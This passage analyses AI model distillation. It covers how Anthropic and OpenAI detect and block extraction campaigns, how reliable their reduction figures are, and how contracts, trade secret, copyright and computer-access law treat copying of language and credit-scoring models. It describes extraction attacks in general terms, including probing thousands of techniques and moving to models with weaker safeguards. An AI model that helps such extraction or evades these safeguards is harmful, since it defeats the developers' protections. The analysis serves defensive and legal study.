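Both companies responded mainly by closing accounts. Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most often, and now asks some suspicious customers to prove their identity. It also tries to identify accounts run by the same organisation and ban them together. OpenAI also removes networks of linked accounts, and 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reported that OpenAI was banning thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week.

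Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Without such sharing, one company's defences can push a copier toward a competitor. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best widely available model. Anthropic says Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American developer because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker.

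Classifiers, models trained to recognise extraction attempts, check the requests themselves. According to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate traffic. On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging customers for requests blocked by safeguards that meet this standard, to make repeated extraction attempts expensive. If the rate applies to individual requests, a fintech that sends 100,000 a day could have up to 100 legitimate ones blocked and still have to pay for them.

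Summarising a model's reasoning makes its stolen answers less useful for training a copy. Anthropic tested this by training a student model on Claude's outputs. The student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, when it learned from the full reasoning, and 71.8% when it learned from summaries. In a similar OpenAI comparison on cybersecurity tests, students that saw the full reasoning generally did better. These comparisons don't show how much the students still learned from the summaries, which depends on how well they scored before training.

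These measures also affect honest customers. Anthropic's newest restrictions forced some developers to change their software. On 8 November many people, including some who said they had used ChatGPT only for themselves, complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts. OpenAI had not explained the closures when 机器之心 reported them, so they may have been unrelated to distillation. In an earlier case, OpenAI restored a security researcher's account after 11 days and apologised. A lender whose loan decisions depended on the model could hardly wait that long, so it would benefit from negotiating a right to notice before suspension.

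### What the 90 to 99% estimate measures

On 12 October Anthropic announced that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the number of tokens (words or parts of words) harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99% (Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026)). According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

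If the same reduction applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, a 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, while a 90% cut would leave 15 million, nearly as many as all three laboratories together had conducted by February.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers used to take 100 units of reasoning, all through accounts that Anthropic had identified, and those accounts now yield 5 units. That looks like a 95% reduction, but if the distillers now take another 20 units through better-disguised accounts, the true reduction is 75%.

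The estimate also leaves out the alternatives available to a laboratory, which can train on Claude's final answers or use another developer's model. It can also buy conversations from a reseller that recorded them, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Martindale describes buying from resellers as particularly hard to prevent. A fall in harvested tokens also doesn't show how much worse the rival's next model will be.

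OpenAI published a different measure on 20 November. In internal tests, attempts by six AI models to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

Even an average success rate of 0.2% would give a copier 6,000 successes a day at Alibaba's peak of three million daily attempts. A copier can also learn which attempts work. Anthropic described a laboratory that tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that had succeeded. Fast bans limit this kind of search, and Anthropic closed some accounts less than two hours after an attack began.

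Distillers pay for the tokens they use, so Anthropic loses money by refusing them, and it says it has given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. This makes it more believable that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't make the estimate of the reduction more precise.

### Whether the ban is fair

An obvious objection is that the developers themselves train their models on copyrighted text. On 1 September the US Justice Department filed a brief in the copyright case between OpenAI and the *New York Times*, arguing that such training is fair use. The three agencies issued their advisory eight days later. Klaassen (2026) argues in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that Washington can't call this training fair use and distillation a malicious attack.

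Distillation also happens between American AI companies. According to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other.

Anthropic replies that distillation is a legitimate method, which it uses on its own models, and that it objects to secret campaigns involving false identities and stolen payment cards. This answers part of the objection, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement and doesn't excuse fraud or breach of contract. But a publisher whose website terms prohibited scraping could make much the same complaint about an AI company that scraped the site anyway.

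The developers also have a weak claim to own what their models write. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) explains that copyright requires a human author, so training on a model's answers probably doesn't infringe it. The contract therefore matters more to an AI company than to Compulife, which could at least argue about copyright in code that people had written.

Trade secret law may protect AI developers more than it seemed to in July. Sokhansanj argued then that *Compulife* didn't extend to distillers because they received only the kind of answers any customer could get. He said obtaining full, non-public reasoning would be different, but saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported such evidence in September. Both companies keep their models' reasoning secret and use technical measures to protect it, and the copiers allegedly used deception to get it. A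 court would still have to decide whether fragments of a model's reasoning are valuable enough to count as trade secrets.

### How much the copiers gained

Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese laboratories' success. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and pointed out that training a model on another model's answers sometimes makes it worse. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving scores for its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

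He took the larger campaigns more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. The fine-tuning data set for Olmo 3, an open model he had worked on, had 20 billion tokens.

The September figures weaken Lambert's argument about DeepSeek, since Anthropic now attributes 12.1 million exchanges over two weeks to the company. By Lambert's method, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, or at least 75 times the Olmo data set. The new figures also weaken Sokhansanj's suggestion, based on DeepSeek's small earlier total, that a laboratory could build a leading model without much distillation.

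But collecting many outputs from a model doesn't prove that training on them helps much. Anthropic's and OpenAI's student models give the most direct evidence of a large benefit, and both companies have an interest in the answer. OpenAI has asked Congress for legislation and tighter export controls, and Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip sales to China. Sokhansanj proposed that a government AI testing centre should measure the effect before Congress gives developers new rights.

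### Bans, lawsuits and bills

Anthropic's February and September statements list bans, detection tools and cooperation with other companies among its responses, but do not mention a lawsuit. Suing would mean proving which company used thousands of false names and then collecting money from it in China. Sokhansanj thinks the US computer-fraud statute is more promising than trade secret law, because a company that opens false accounts to get around a ban does more than break the terms of service.

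The US government has treated distillation mainly as a national security issue. According to CNAS (2026), a security think tank, the White House found in a memorandum of 23 April that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. That month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions.

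A broadly worded law could also affect ordinary businesses. The Center for Data Innovation warns that it might criminalise standard benchmarking, in which a tester gives several models the same tasks and compares their answers. A bank would want to run such tests before choosing a model to read its customers' documents.

### What carries over to a scoring API

A company that sells credit scores under contract rarely has to worry about false accounts, but it does have to worry about resellers. A firm that bought a million saved scores and credit files from a careless intermediary would have no contract with that company. The company can reduce this risk by requiring its approval for each reseller, as OpenAI now does, and by forbidding lenders to pass scores on.

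The agencies' advice to compare use with subscriptions would work better for a score seller than for an AI company, because the seller can ask a lender how many loan applications it receives. A bank with 10,000 applications a month might reasonably request 12,000 scores, but the seller can question a request for 60,000. This check would not catch a bank that trained a model only on scores it had bought for real applicants.

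Limiting how many outputs a copier can collect also protects a scoring model much less than a language model. Language models have so many abilities that a copier wants millions of exchanges, whereas Tramèr and colleagues copied a credit model with 1,150 queries. Amrock downloaded 150,000 Value Reports from HouseCanary, so a 99% reduction would still have left it with 1,500.

Some of the other measures don't suit credit scoring. Anthropic withholds Claude's reasoning, but a score seller can't withhold reason codes, because lenders need them to explain refusals. The agencies also advised developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. In lending, this would harm applicants in the same way as adding noise to scores.

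Cutting off a bank within two hours would also harm its applicants, and the seller would lose a major customer over a suspicion. But the seller knows who the bank is, and the bank can afford to pay damages, as PennyMac did. A right to inspect the bank's systems is therefore probably more useful to a score seller than a better classifier, because the seller lacks evidence of what the bank did with the scores.

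## How the prohibitions are worded and when courts enforce them

A score seller that suspects a bank of copying can inspect the bank's systems only if their contract allows it, and can claim damages for breach only if the contract forbade what the bank did. Fintech companies differ widely in how they word their bans on copying.

### What fintech terms forbid

Brex, a corporate card provider, has a narrow ban. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on reverse engineering Services* (2026), customers may not reverse engineer or decompile Brex's services, or otherwise use them "to attempt to derive the source code". ConductAtlas found similar clauses on 271 of the 343 platforms whose terms it monitors. Brex's wording suits ordinary software better than models, because someone can copy a model without seeing any source code, as Tramèr and colleagues did. A copier could argue that the words "or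 otherwise" limit the whole ban, including the part on reverse engineering, to attempts to obtain source code.

Plaid connects apps to people's bank accounts. Its *Developer Terms of Use* forbid even an attempt to reverse engineer its services, "except as permitted by law". RealPage, a property-software company, passes Plaid's conditions on to its own customers in its *Additional Terms Governing Income Verification Services and Identity Verification Services*, which extend the ban to "ideas, or algorithms". Someone who tried to work out the weights behind a result would break this term even if they failed. Plaid also bans attempts to use its services or output to create a "substitute or similar service" (ConductAtlas, 2026).

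Stripe's bans are the most detailed. Stripe (2026) forbids customers of Radar, its fraud-detection product, from using risk scores to develop, test, validate, train, enhance or deploy a model that is similar to Stripe's services or could replace them. The word "test" makes this a partial ban on benchmarking, because a merchant that compared a rival's fraud model with Radar's scores would be testing a substitute with them.

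Stripe's *Issuing Signals API (Preview)* (2026), which covers fraud scores for companies that issue cards, omits "develop" and "test" but extends the ban to models "derived from" the service. If a card issuer trained a model on those scores to decide which customers to phone first about disputed payments, the model wouldn't replace Stripe's service, but it would arguably be derived from it. A separate term forbids the issuer from using the service to train or improve its own products.

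Revolut, a digital bank, tells outside developers in plain language that they may not reverse engineer or copy its programming interfaces, circumvent rate limits or build competing products. The ban on circumventing rate limits is the easiest to enforce, because Revolut's logs could prove a breach. The ban on competing products could be very broad, since a digital bank competes with much of the fintech industry.

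Suppliers of prediction APIs restrict the number or type of queries rather than banning all automated access, because these APIs exist for programs to use. Stripe, for example, forbids test or dummy data on the version of Radar that helps online platforms check their sellers. That would rule out the invented inputs used in most extraction experiments, but not copying the model with genuine transactions.

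### The clauses that support a ban

Stripe Radar's users may not download or store its scores. A breach of this rule is easier to prove than a breach of the training ban, because an inspector only has to find the saved scores. Stripe can require a user to supply compliance information within 14 days and suspend a user who doesn't. RealPage's terms provide for compliance reviews during business hours.

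Users must also delete Radar's data when the agreement ends or whenever Stripe asks. But the contract defines that data as what the user receives from the service, so the duty may not cover a model the user trains on it. A supplier that wants derived models deleted should name them in the contract. This remedy has a precedent in US consumer protection, where a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition algorithms built from its users' pictures.

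Stripe's general terms exclude both parties' liability for lost profits, except for certain claims, according to ConductAtlas' *Stripe Terms of Service* (2026). A supplier that hopes to recover avoided licence fees as damages, as Black Knight did, should also make sure the exceptions cover a breach of the ban.

The parties can also agree on damages in advance. American courts generally enforce the agreed sum if it was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if it is a penalty. The social network X charges $15,000 per million posts to anyone who breaks its terms by viewing more than a million in a day. A charge based on volume would give the supplier of a scoring model little compensation. At X's rate, even without the daily threshold, the charge would be $17.25 for the 1,150 queries used to copy the German Credit tree and $2,250 for Amrock's 150,000 reports. A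 sum based on the licence fee would be closer to the supplier's loss.

Customers may want protection too. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, offers sample contract terms for companies that buy AI. The terms define an attempt to extract the model as an "AI Security Incident" and include a section on notifying customers of such incidents. A score seller that accepted similar terms might have to tell one bank that another had tried to copy the seller's model.

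### A model clause

A short clause for a company that sells scores to lenders might read:

> The Customer must not, and must not help anyone else to, (1) use the Service to discover how the Model works; (2) use Outputs to develop, train, test or calibrate a model with a similar function; (3) submit invented or altered records outside the test system; or (4) exceed the agreed number of queries. After a breach, the Customer must delete all Outputs and every model developed with them. The Customer may test the Model for accuracy and unlawful discrimination and report the results to any regulator.

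| Phrase | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| "help anyone else" | A bank that gives saved scores to a software firm | The software firm, which has agreed to nothing |
| "discover how the Model works" | Solving for a scorecard's weights | Arguably, training a neural network to match the scores without examining how it does so |
| "develop, train, test or calibrate" | That neural network, or a rival score adjusted to the same scale | A model built only from the bank's own repayment records |
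| "invented or altered records" | Path-finding, or pairs of applicants who differ in one feature | Training on real applicants' scores |
| "agreed number of queries" | Bulk collection | The few dozen queries that can reveal a simple model |
| "every model developed with them" | A copy on the bank's own computers | A copy that the bank has already sold |

The effect of the permission in the last sentence depends on which model the test system runs. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to submit pairs of invented applicants, which the third ban allows only in the test system. The auditor would learn little about real decisions if that system runs a simplified model. A test system that runs the real model could also be used to copy it, so the supplier should cap and log queries there as well.

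### Whether the user agreed

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reports that most US courts enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. It describes a 2025 appeal ruling that terms bind users who had to click to accept them, but not visitors to a website that merely posts them. Under the same ruling, if a notice beside a sign-in button states that anyone who continues accepts the terms, whether they are binding depends on the design of the page.

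A company that sells a prediction API can avoid most disputes over whether a customer agreed to its terms by requiring a signature or a click before it issues an access key. Stripe (2025) stated that its agreement took effect when a customer first used its services. According to ConductAtlas, Stripe's September 2026 terms make customers legally responsible for what their AI agents do.

Open web pages are harder to protect. In January 2024 a California judge rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that collects web data. Meta's terms covered people who used its services through an account, and Bright Data had scraped public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. A quote site with no login, like Compulife's, would need terms that clearly apply to every visitor and a page that makes visitors accept them.

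Repeated use can also create a contract. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company sent automated queries to a database of website owners every day. The terms appeared only after each answer, but the appeals court held that the company had accepted them by continuing to send queries once it knew them. A warning letter with the terms attached can therefore help a system's owner, since a scraper that continues after receiving it can't easily deny knowing the terms.

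### Whether copyright law displaces the claim

Contract claims in the United States normally arise under state law. Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Courts typically ask whether the claim has an "extra element" that makes it qualitatively different from a copyright claim, according to Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024). They disagree about whether a contractual promise counts as an extra element.

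In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago held that copyright law usually does not override a contract that restricts how a buyer uses data. ProCD sold telephone listings on discs under a licence that banned commercial use, and a buyer put the listings online. The court reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only those who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone.

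In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit applied this reasoning to reverse engineering. Harold Bowers sold add-on software for computer-aided design with a licence in the box that banned reverse engineering. A rival, Baystate, bought his product, studied it and released a similar one. A jury awarded Bowers about $3.8 million for breach of contract. The Federal Circuit upheld the award, holding that a contract can forbid reverse engineering that copyright law would allow. Judge Dyk dissented, arguing that this would let any publisher abolish the freedom to reverse engineer by using a standard licence that buyers couldn't negotiate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

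A federal appeals court in New York reached a different result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius publishes song lyrics that its users transcribe, but it doesn't own the copyright in them. It accused Google of breaching its terms by displaying its transcriptions. Genius had hidden a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in its lyrics as a watermark, and the pattern reappeared in Google's results. The court still held that federal law displaced the claim, because the promise not to copy protected the same thing as copyright, which is control over reproduction. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2023.

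Judge William Alsup used a broader test in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). He asked whether enforcing X's ban on scraping would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, even if the ban passed the usual test. X's users own their posts, and X has only a non-exclusive licence to them. Alsup held that X was trying to stop others from copying posts it did not own, to override the public's right of fair use, and to control facts that Congress had left anyone free to copy. He later let X pursue narrower claims that scraping had burdened its servers.

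In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, Rub (2024) praises this approach and notes that it avoids a series of Ninth Circuit rulings that rejected the usual preemption defence in contract cases. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling*, Alsup also drew on the concern about "information monopolies" that the Ninth Circuit raised in an earlier scraping case. His decision doesn't bind other judges.

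These rulings are a greater threat to a ban on scraping public home valuations than to a bank's contract for credit scores. Alsup expressly distinguished X's standard terms from a negotiated contract between two sophisticated companies. Henderson and Lemley add that a promise to pay usually escapes preemption, and a promise of confidentiality also differs from a ban on copying. It is less clear whether a bare number such as a credit score falls within copyright's subject matter. Most courts hold that copyright law also preempts claims over uncopyrightable facts and ideas, but the Eleventh Circuit, which decided Compulife's case, has held otherwise for ideas.

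Enforcement also depends on the court's location. A supplier whose contract sends disputes to Chicago will litigate under *ProCD*, while one that chooses New York will have to distinguish *Genius*. Many fintech contracts, including Stripe's, send disputes to private arbitration instead, which is one reason there are few published rulings.

### How a ban changes trade secret law

Suppose a bank agrees not to reverse engineer a credit score, then works out the formula from a million scores it has bought. This breaks the contract in both the United States and the EU, but the breach affects a trade secret claim differently in each.

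A contractual ban can make reverse engineering improper under the Texas law that governed HouseCanary's case, but not under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. In the EU, Article 3 of the Trade Secrets Directive protects a person who studies a product in their lawful possession only if they have no "legally valid duty" to limit what they learn.

The American owner could also rely on the federal act's coverage of the use of a secret acquired under a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. If the contract restricts the use of scores, the owner can argue that the bank acquired the formula under such a duty. The bank would reply that its duty applied only to the scores and that it worked out the formula through its own lawful analysis. The owner's position would be stronger if the contract expressly treated anything learned from the scores as the supplier's confidential information.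 Even then, Henderson and Lemley think there is a strong policy argument against letting standard internet terms override a limit that federal law places on trade secret rights.

The European rule has a gap too. Article 3 also protects the study of products "made available to the public", and the condition about legal duties seems to apply only to products in somebody's possession. On that reading, Article 3 would allow a visitor to work out the model behind a free home-valuation website even if the site's terms forbade it, although the visitor might still be liable for breach of contract. It is also debatable whether a prediction API's customer "possesses" a model that runs on the supplier's computer.

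### Terms that EU law makes void

The EU Software Directive limits what a licence can forbid. Anyone with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test it during permitted use to work out the ideas behind it, and a contract term that takes this right away is void. The directive also protects decompiling (translating a program back into readable code) when this is necessary to make other software work with it. Because of these rules, Stripe and Plaid ban reverse engineering only as far as the law permits.

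*SAS Institute v. World Programming* tested the rule in Europe and the United States. SAS sells statistical software that banks and other companies use to analyse data. World Programming, a British company, bought a cheap edition meant for learning, studied how it behaved and wrote a program that ran customers' existing SAS scripts. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2012 that copyright doesn't protect a program's functions, and that SAS couldn't use its licence to stop a customer from studying them. The English courts then rejected SAS's claims over World Programming's study of the software.

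SAS also sued in North Carolina, where a court held that World Programming had broken the same licence's ban on reverse engineering. The jury awarded $26.4 million, which the court tripled to $79.1 million under a state law on unfair trade practices. An appeals court upheld the award in 2017, but an English judge refused to enforce it in 2018. The effect of a ban can therefore depend on which country's courts hear the case.

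The Software Directive probably doesn't help the customer of a hosted model. It protects someone with a right to use a copy, and a bank that sends applicants' details to a prediction API never receives one. A bureau that runs FICO's software on its own computers has a stronger claim to that protection, at least for the software. It is unsettled whether a file of learned weights is a computer program.

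A customer's right to study a product doesn't expressly cover what the customer does with the knowledge gained, so a carefully written ban on building competing products might be enforceable where a ban on studying the product would not. This gives a European supplier a reason to include both bans.

The EU Database Directive gives lawful users of a database some rights that no contract can remove, but only if the directive protects that database. The Court of Justice held this in 2015 in a case between Ryanair and PR Aviation, which ran a Dutch website that compared airfares using data scraped from Ryanair's site. Ryanair made visitors tick a box to accept terms that banned automated scraping for commercial purposes, and PR Aviation relied on the directive's rights in its defence. Under the ruling, if the directive did not protect Ryanair's data, Ryanair could restrict its use by contract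 as far as national law allowed.

Oddly, the owner of an unprotected database can therefore impose stricter terms than the owner of a protected one. This could benefit companies that publish scores or valuations. In an earlier case about horse-racing data, the Court of Justice held that the EU's special database right covers investment in collecting existing information, not in creating it. A table of values generated by a model looks more like created information. If the directive doesn't protect the table, it also doesn't give users any rights that override the contract.

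### Strangers to the contract and computer-access law

If a bank gives its saved scores to a software firm that trains a model on them, the supplier can sue the bank for breach of contract but not the firm, because the firm never agreed to the contract. Henderson and Lemley consider this a serious weakness for AI companies, whose outputs circulate in public data sets.

The supplier may still have a claim if the firm persuaded the bank to break its promise, although Alsup held that copyright law displaced X's claim of that kind too. Trade secret law can reach further, because the US act makes the firm liable if it knew or had reason to know that it was using a secret obtained through someone's breach of a duty of secrecy. But the supplier must show that the scores or the model contained a secret, which it would not have to show in a contract claim against the bank.

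The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-access law, applies to strangers as well as customers. It prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the user is authorised to see. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break this law when he searched a database in exchange for money, because he was allowed to use that database for work. A bank with a valid access key therefore probably doesn't break the law merely by using the scores for a forbidden purpose.

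The bank's legal position changes if the supplier revokes its key and the bank returns under a false name. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that a company had violated the law by continuing to access Facebook despite a warning letter and technical blocks. The same court held in 2022 that the company hiQ had probably not violated the law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Civil claims usually require a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion. A short series of extraction queries might not cause that much.

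hiQ's success on this point didn't protect it from its contract. A judge later found that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited the scraping, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and an order to stop.

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems similarly limits criminal liability. It covers access that breaks through a security measure. According to its preamble, breaking a website's terms of service should not lead to prosecution when that is the only reason the access is considered unauthorised.

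### Henderson and Lemley's case against AI terms

Henderson and Lemley argue that the restrictions attached to AI models are much weaker than they look. Copyright law probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because no human author chose the numbers, and it probably doesn't protect the outputs either. Contract claims then look like attempts to recreate a right that Congress withheld, and bans on competition are the most vulnerable. Damages are hard to prove, since a company that doesn't own its outputs can't easily show that copying them caused it a loss. When they wrote, no AI developer had sought damages or an injunction for breach of such terms, though some had suspended accounts.

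They also give a tactical reason why developers are reluctant to sue. AI companies train their models on scraped websites, often despite those sites' terms, so they benefit if copyright law preempts such terms. A developer that sued over distillation and won could lose that defence against website owners, while a loss could strengthen the argument that copyright law preempts the developer's own contracts.

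The argument is weaker for companies that sell scores and valuations to businesses, because their customers usually sign a contract, pay and receive confidential material. The tactical problem is smaller too, because a credit bureau that licenses its data from lenders has less to fear from enforceable contracts than a company that scrapes the web. Proving a loss isn't always so hard either. Black Knight recovered about $150 million by showing which fees PennyMac had avoided, and it didn't need to own copyright in a mortgage calculation to do so. The $79.1 million judgment in *SAS* also came from a standard click-through licence.

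But these cases involved determined owners, years of litigation and defendants with money. They are weak evidence that courts would enforce the terms of a free website whose visitors never clicked to accept them, and Henderson and Lemley's doubts are well founded there. Their objection to bans on competition also matters for signed contracts. Courts are more suspicious of a supplier that makes customers promise not to compete than of one that refuses to serve them, and antitrust law may limit a dominant firm's use of such promises, as FICO's case illustrates.

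A supplier can enforce its terms without going to court by suspending an account. The threat of suspension makes even a legally doubtful ban effective against a customer that needs the service every day, but not against someone who has already finished copying the model.

### Room for researchers, auditors and supervisors

An auditor who invents applicants to test a model for discrimination may break the same terms as a competitor copying it, but American courts have limited the criminal risk. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fictitious profiles on job websites to test the sites' algorithms for discrimination. A federal judge held that breaking the sites' terms would not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that law.

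Researchers can still face a contract claim. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had scraped posts for reports on hate speech, and claimed millions of dollars in lost advertising. A district judge dismissed the case in March 2024, largely because X sought compensation for the effect of the reports and not for harm from the scraping. X appealed, and the ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute supported the researchers in their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024). By the judge's reasoning, a lender that lost customers after an audit exposed discrimination would struggle to recover the lost business through a contract claim, though it might recover the cost of handling the audit's queries.

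Bans on publishing test results can also be challenged. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus software maker Network Associates from using a licence term that forbade customers to publish benchmarks or reviews without its approval.

The EU gives research organisations the right to analyse copyrighted works and protected databases by computer for scientific research if they have lawful access, and a contract can't remove that right. But as in Ryanair's case, this protection against contract terms applies only to material covered by copyright or database right. If neither covers a table of scores, the contract may be the only rule.

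Supervisors have statutory powers, so they don't need the supplier's permission. US banking regulators can examine both banks and the companies that perform certain services for them. The EU's AI Act classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and lets authorities request documentation, training data and, in limited circumstances, source code. A bank can't refuse such a request because the model is confidential under its contract. The US trade secrets act also gives immunity to people, including employees, who confidentially report suspected lawbreaking to a government official or lawyer.

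Independent auditors have no comparable general right. Their safest route is a written exception in the contract, such as the last sentence of the model clause, that sets an agreed number of queries and lets them publish their conclusions. The exception also helps the supplier tell an audit from an attack in its logs.

### Bans and monitoring as reasonable measures

A company loses its trade secret claim if it didn't take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Broker Genius, which sold software for pricing event tickets automatically, asked a New York judge to block a former customer's rival product on trade secret grounds. The judge refused in 2017 because Broker Genius had shown customers how its software worked without requiring them to keep it secret. In a related case in 2018, he granted an injunction against another rival, relying on a contract term that banned customers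 from creating derivative works. That term couldn't support a trade secret claim because it didn't require customers to keep the software's workings secret.

A score seller should ban extraction and require customers to keep the scores, and anything learned from them, confidential. Query limits and logs are better evidence of care than these contract terms alone, especially if the seller questions customers who exceed their limits and records their answers.

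An owner that detects scraping but doesn't act on it risks losing the right to enforce its ban. LinkedIn's employees had known about hiQ's business for years before the company objected. hiQ argued that LinkedIn had given up its right to enforce the ban, and the judge left that defence for trial, but the case settled first. An owner that tolerates scraping by a useful partner should give that partner written permission, so that a competitor can't later cite the partner's scraping as proof that the owner didn't enforce the rule.

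Reasonable secrecy measures also can't protect information that outsiders can readily work out by proper means. If thirty ordinary queries reveal a lender's two-feature model, a contractual ban on copying it may do little for a federal trade secret claim. The lender might still win damages from a customer that broke its promise, but it would get nothing from a stranger who obtained the same answers without agreeing to any terms.
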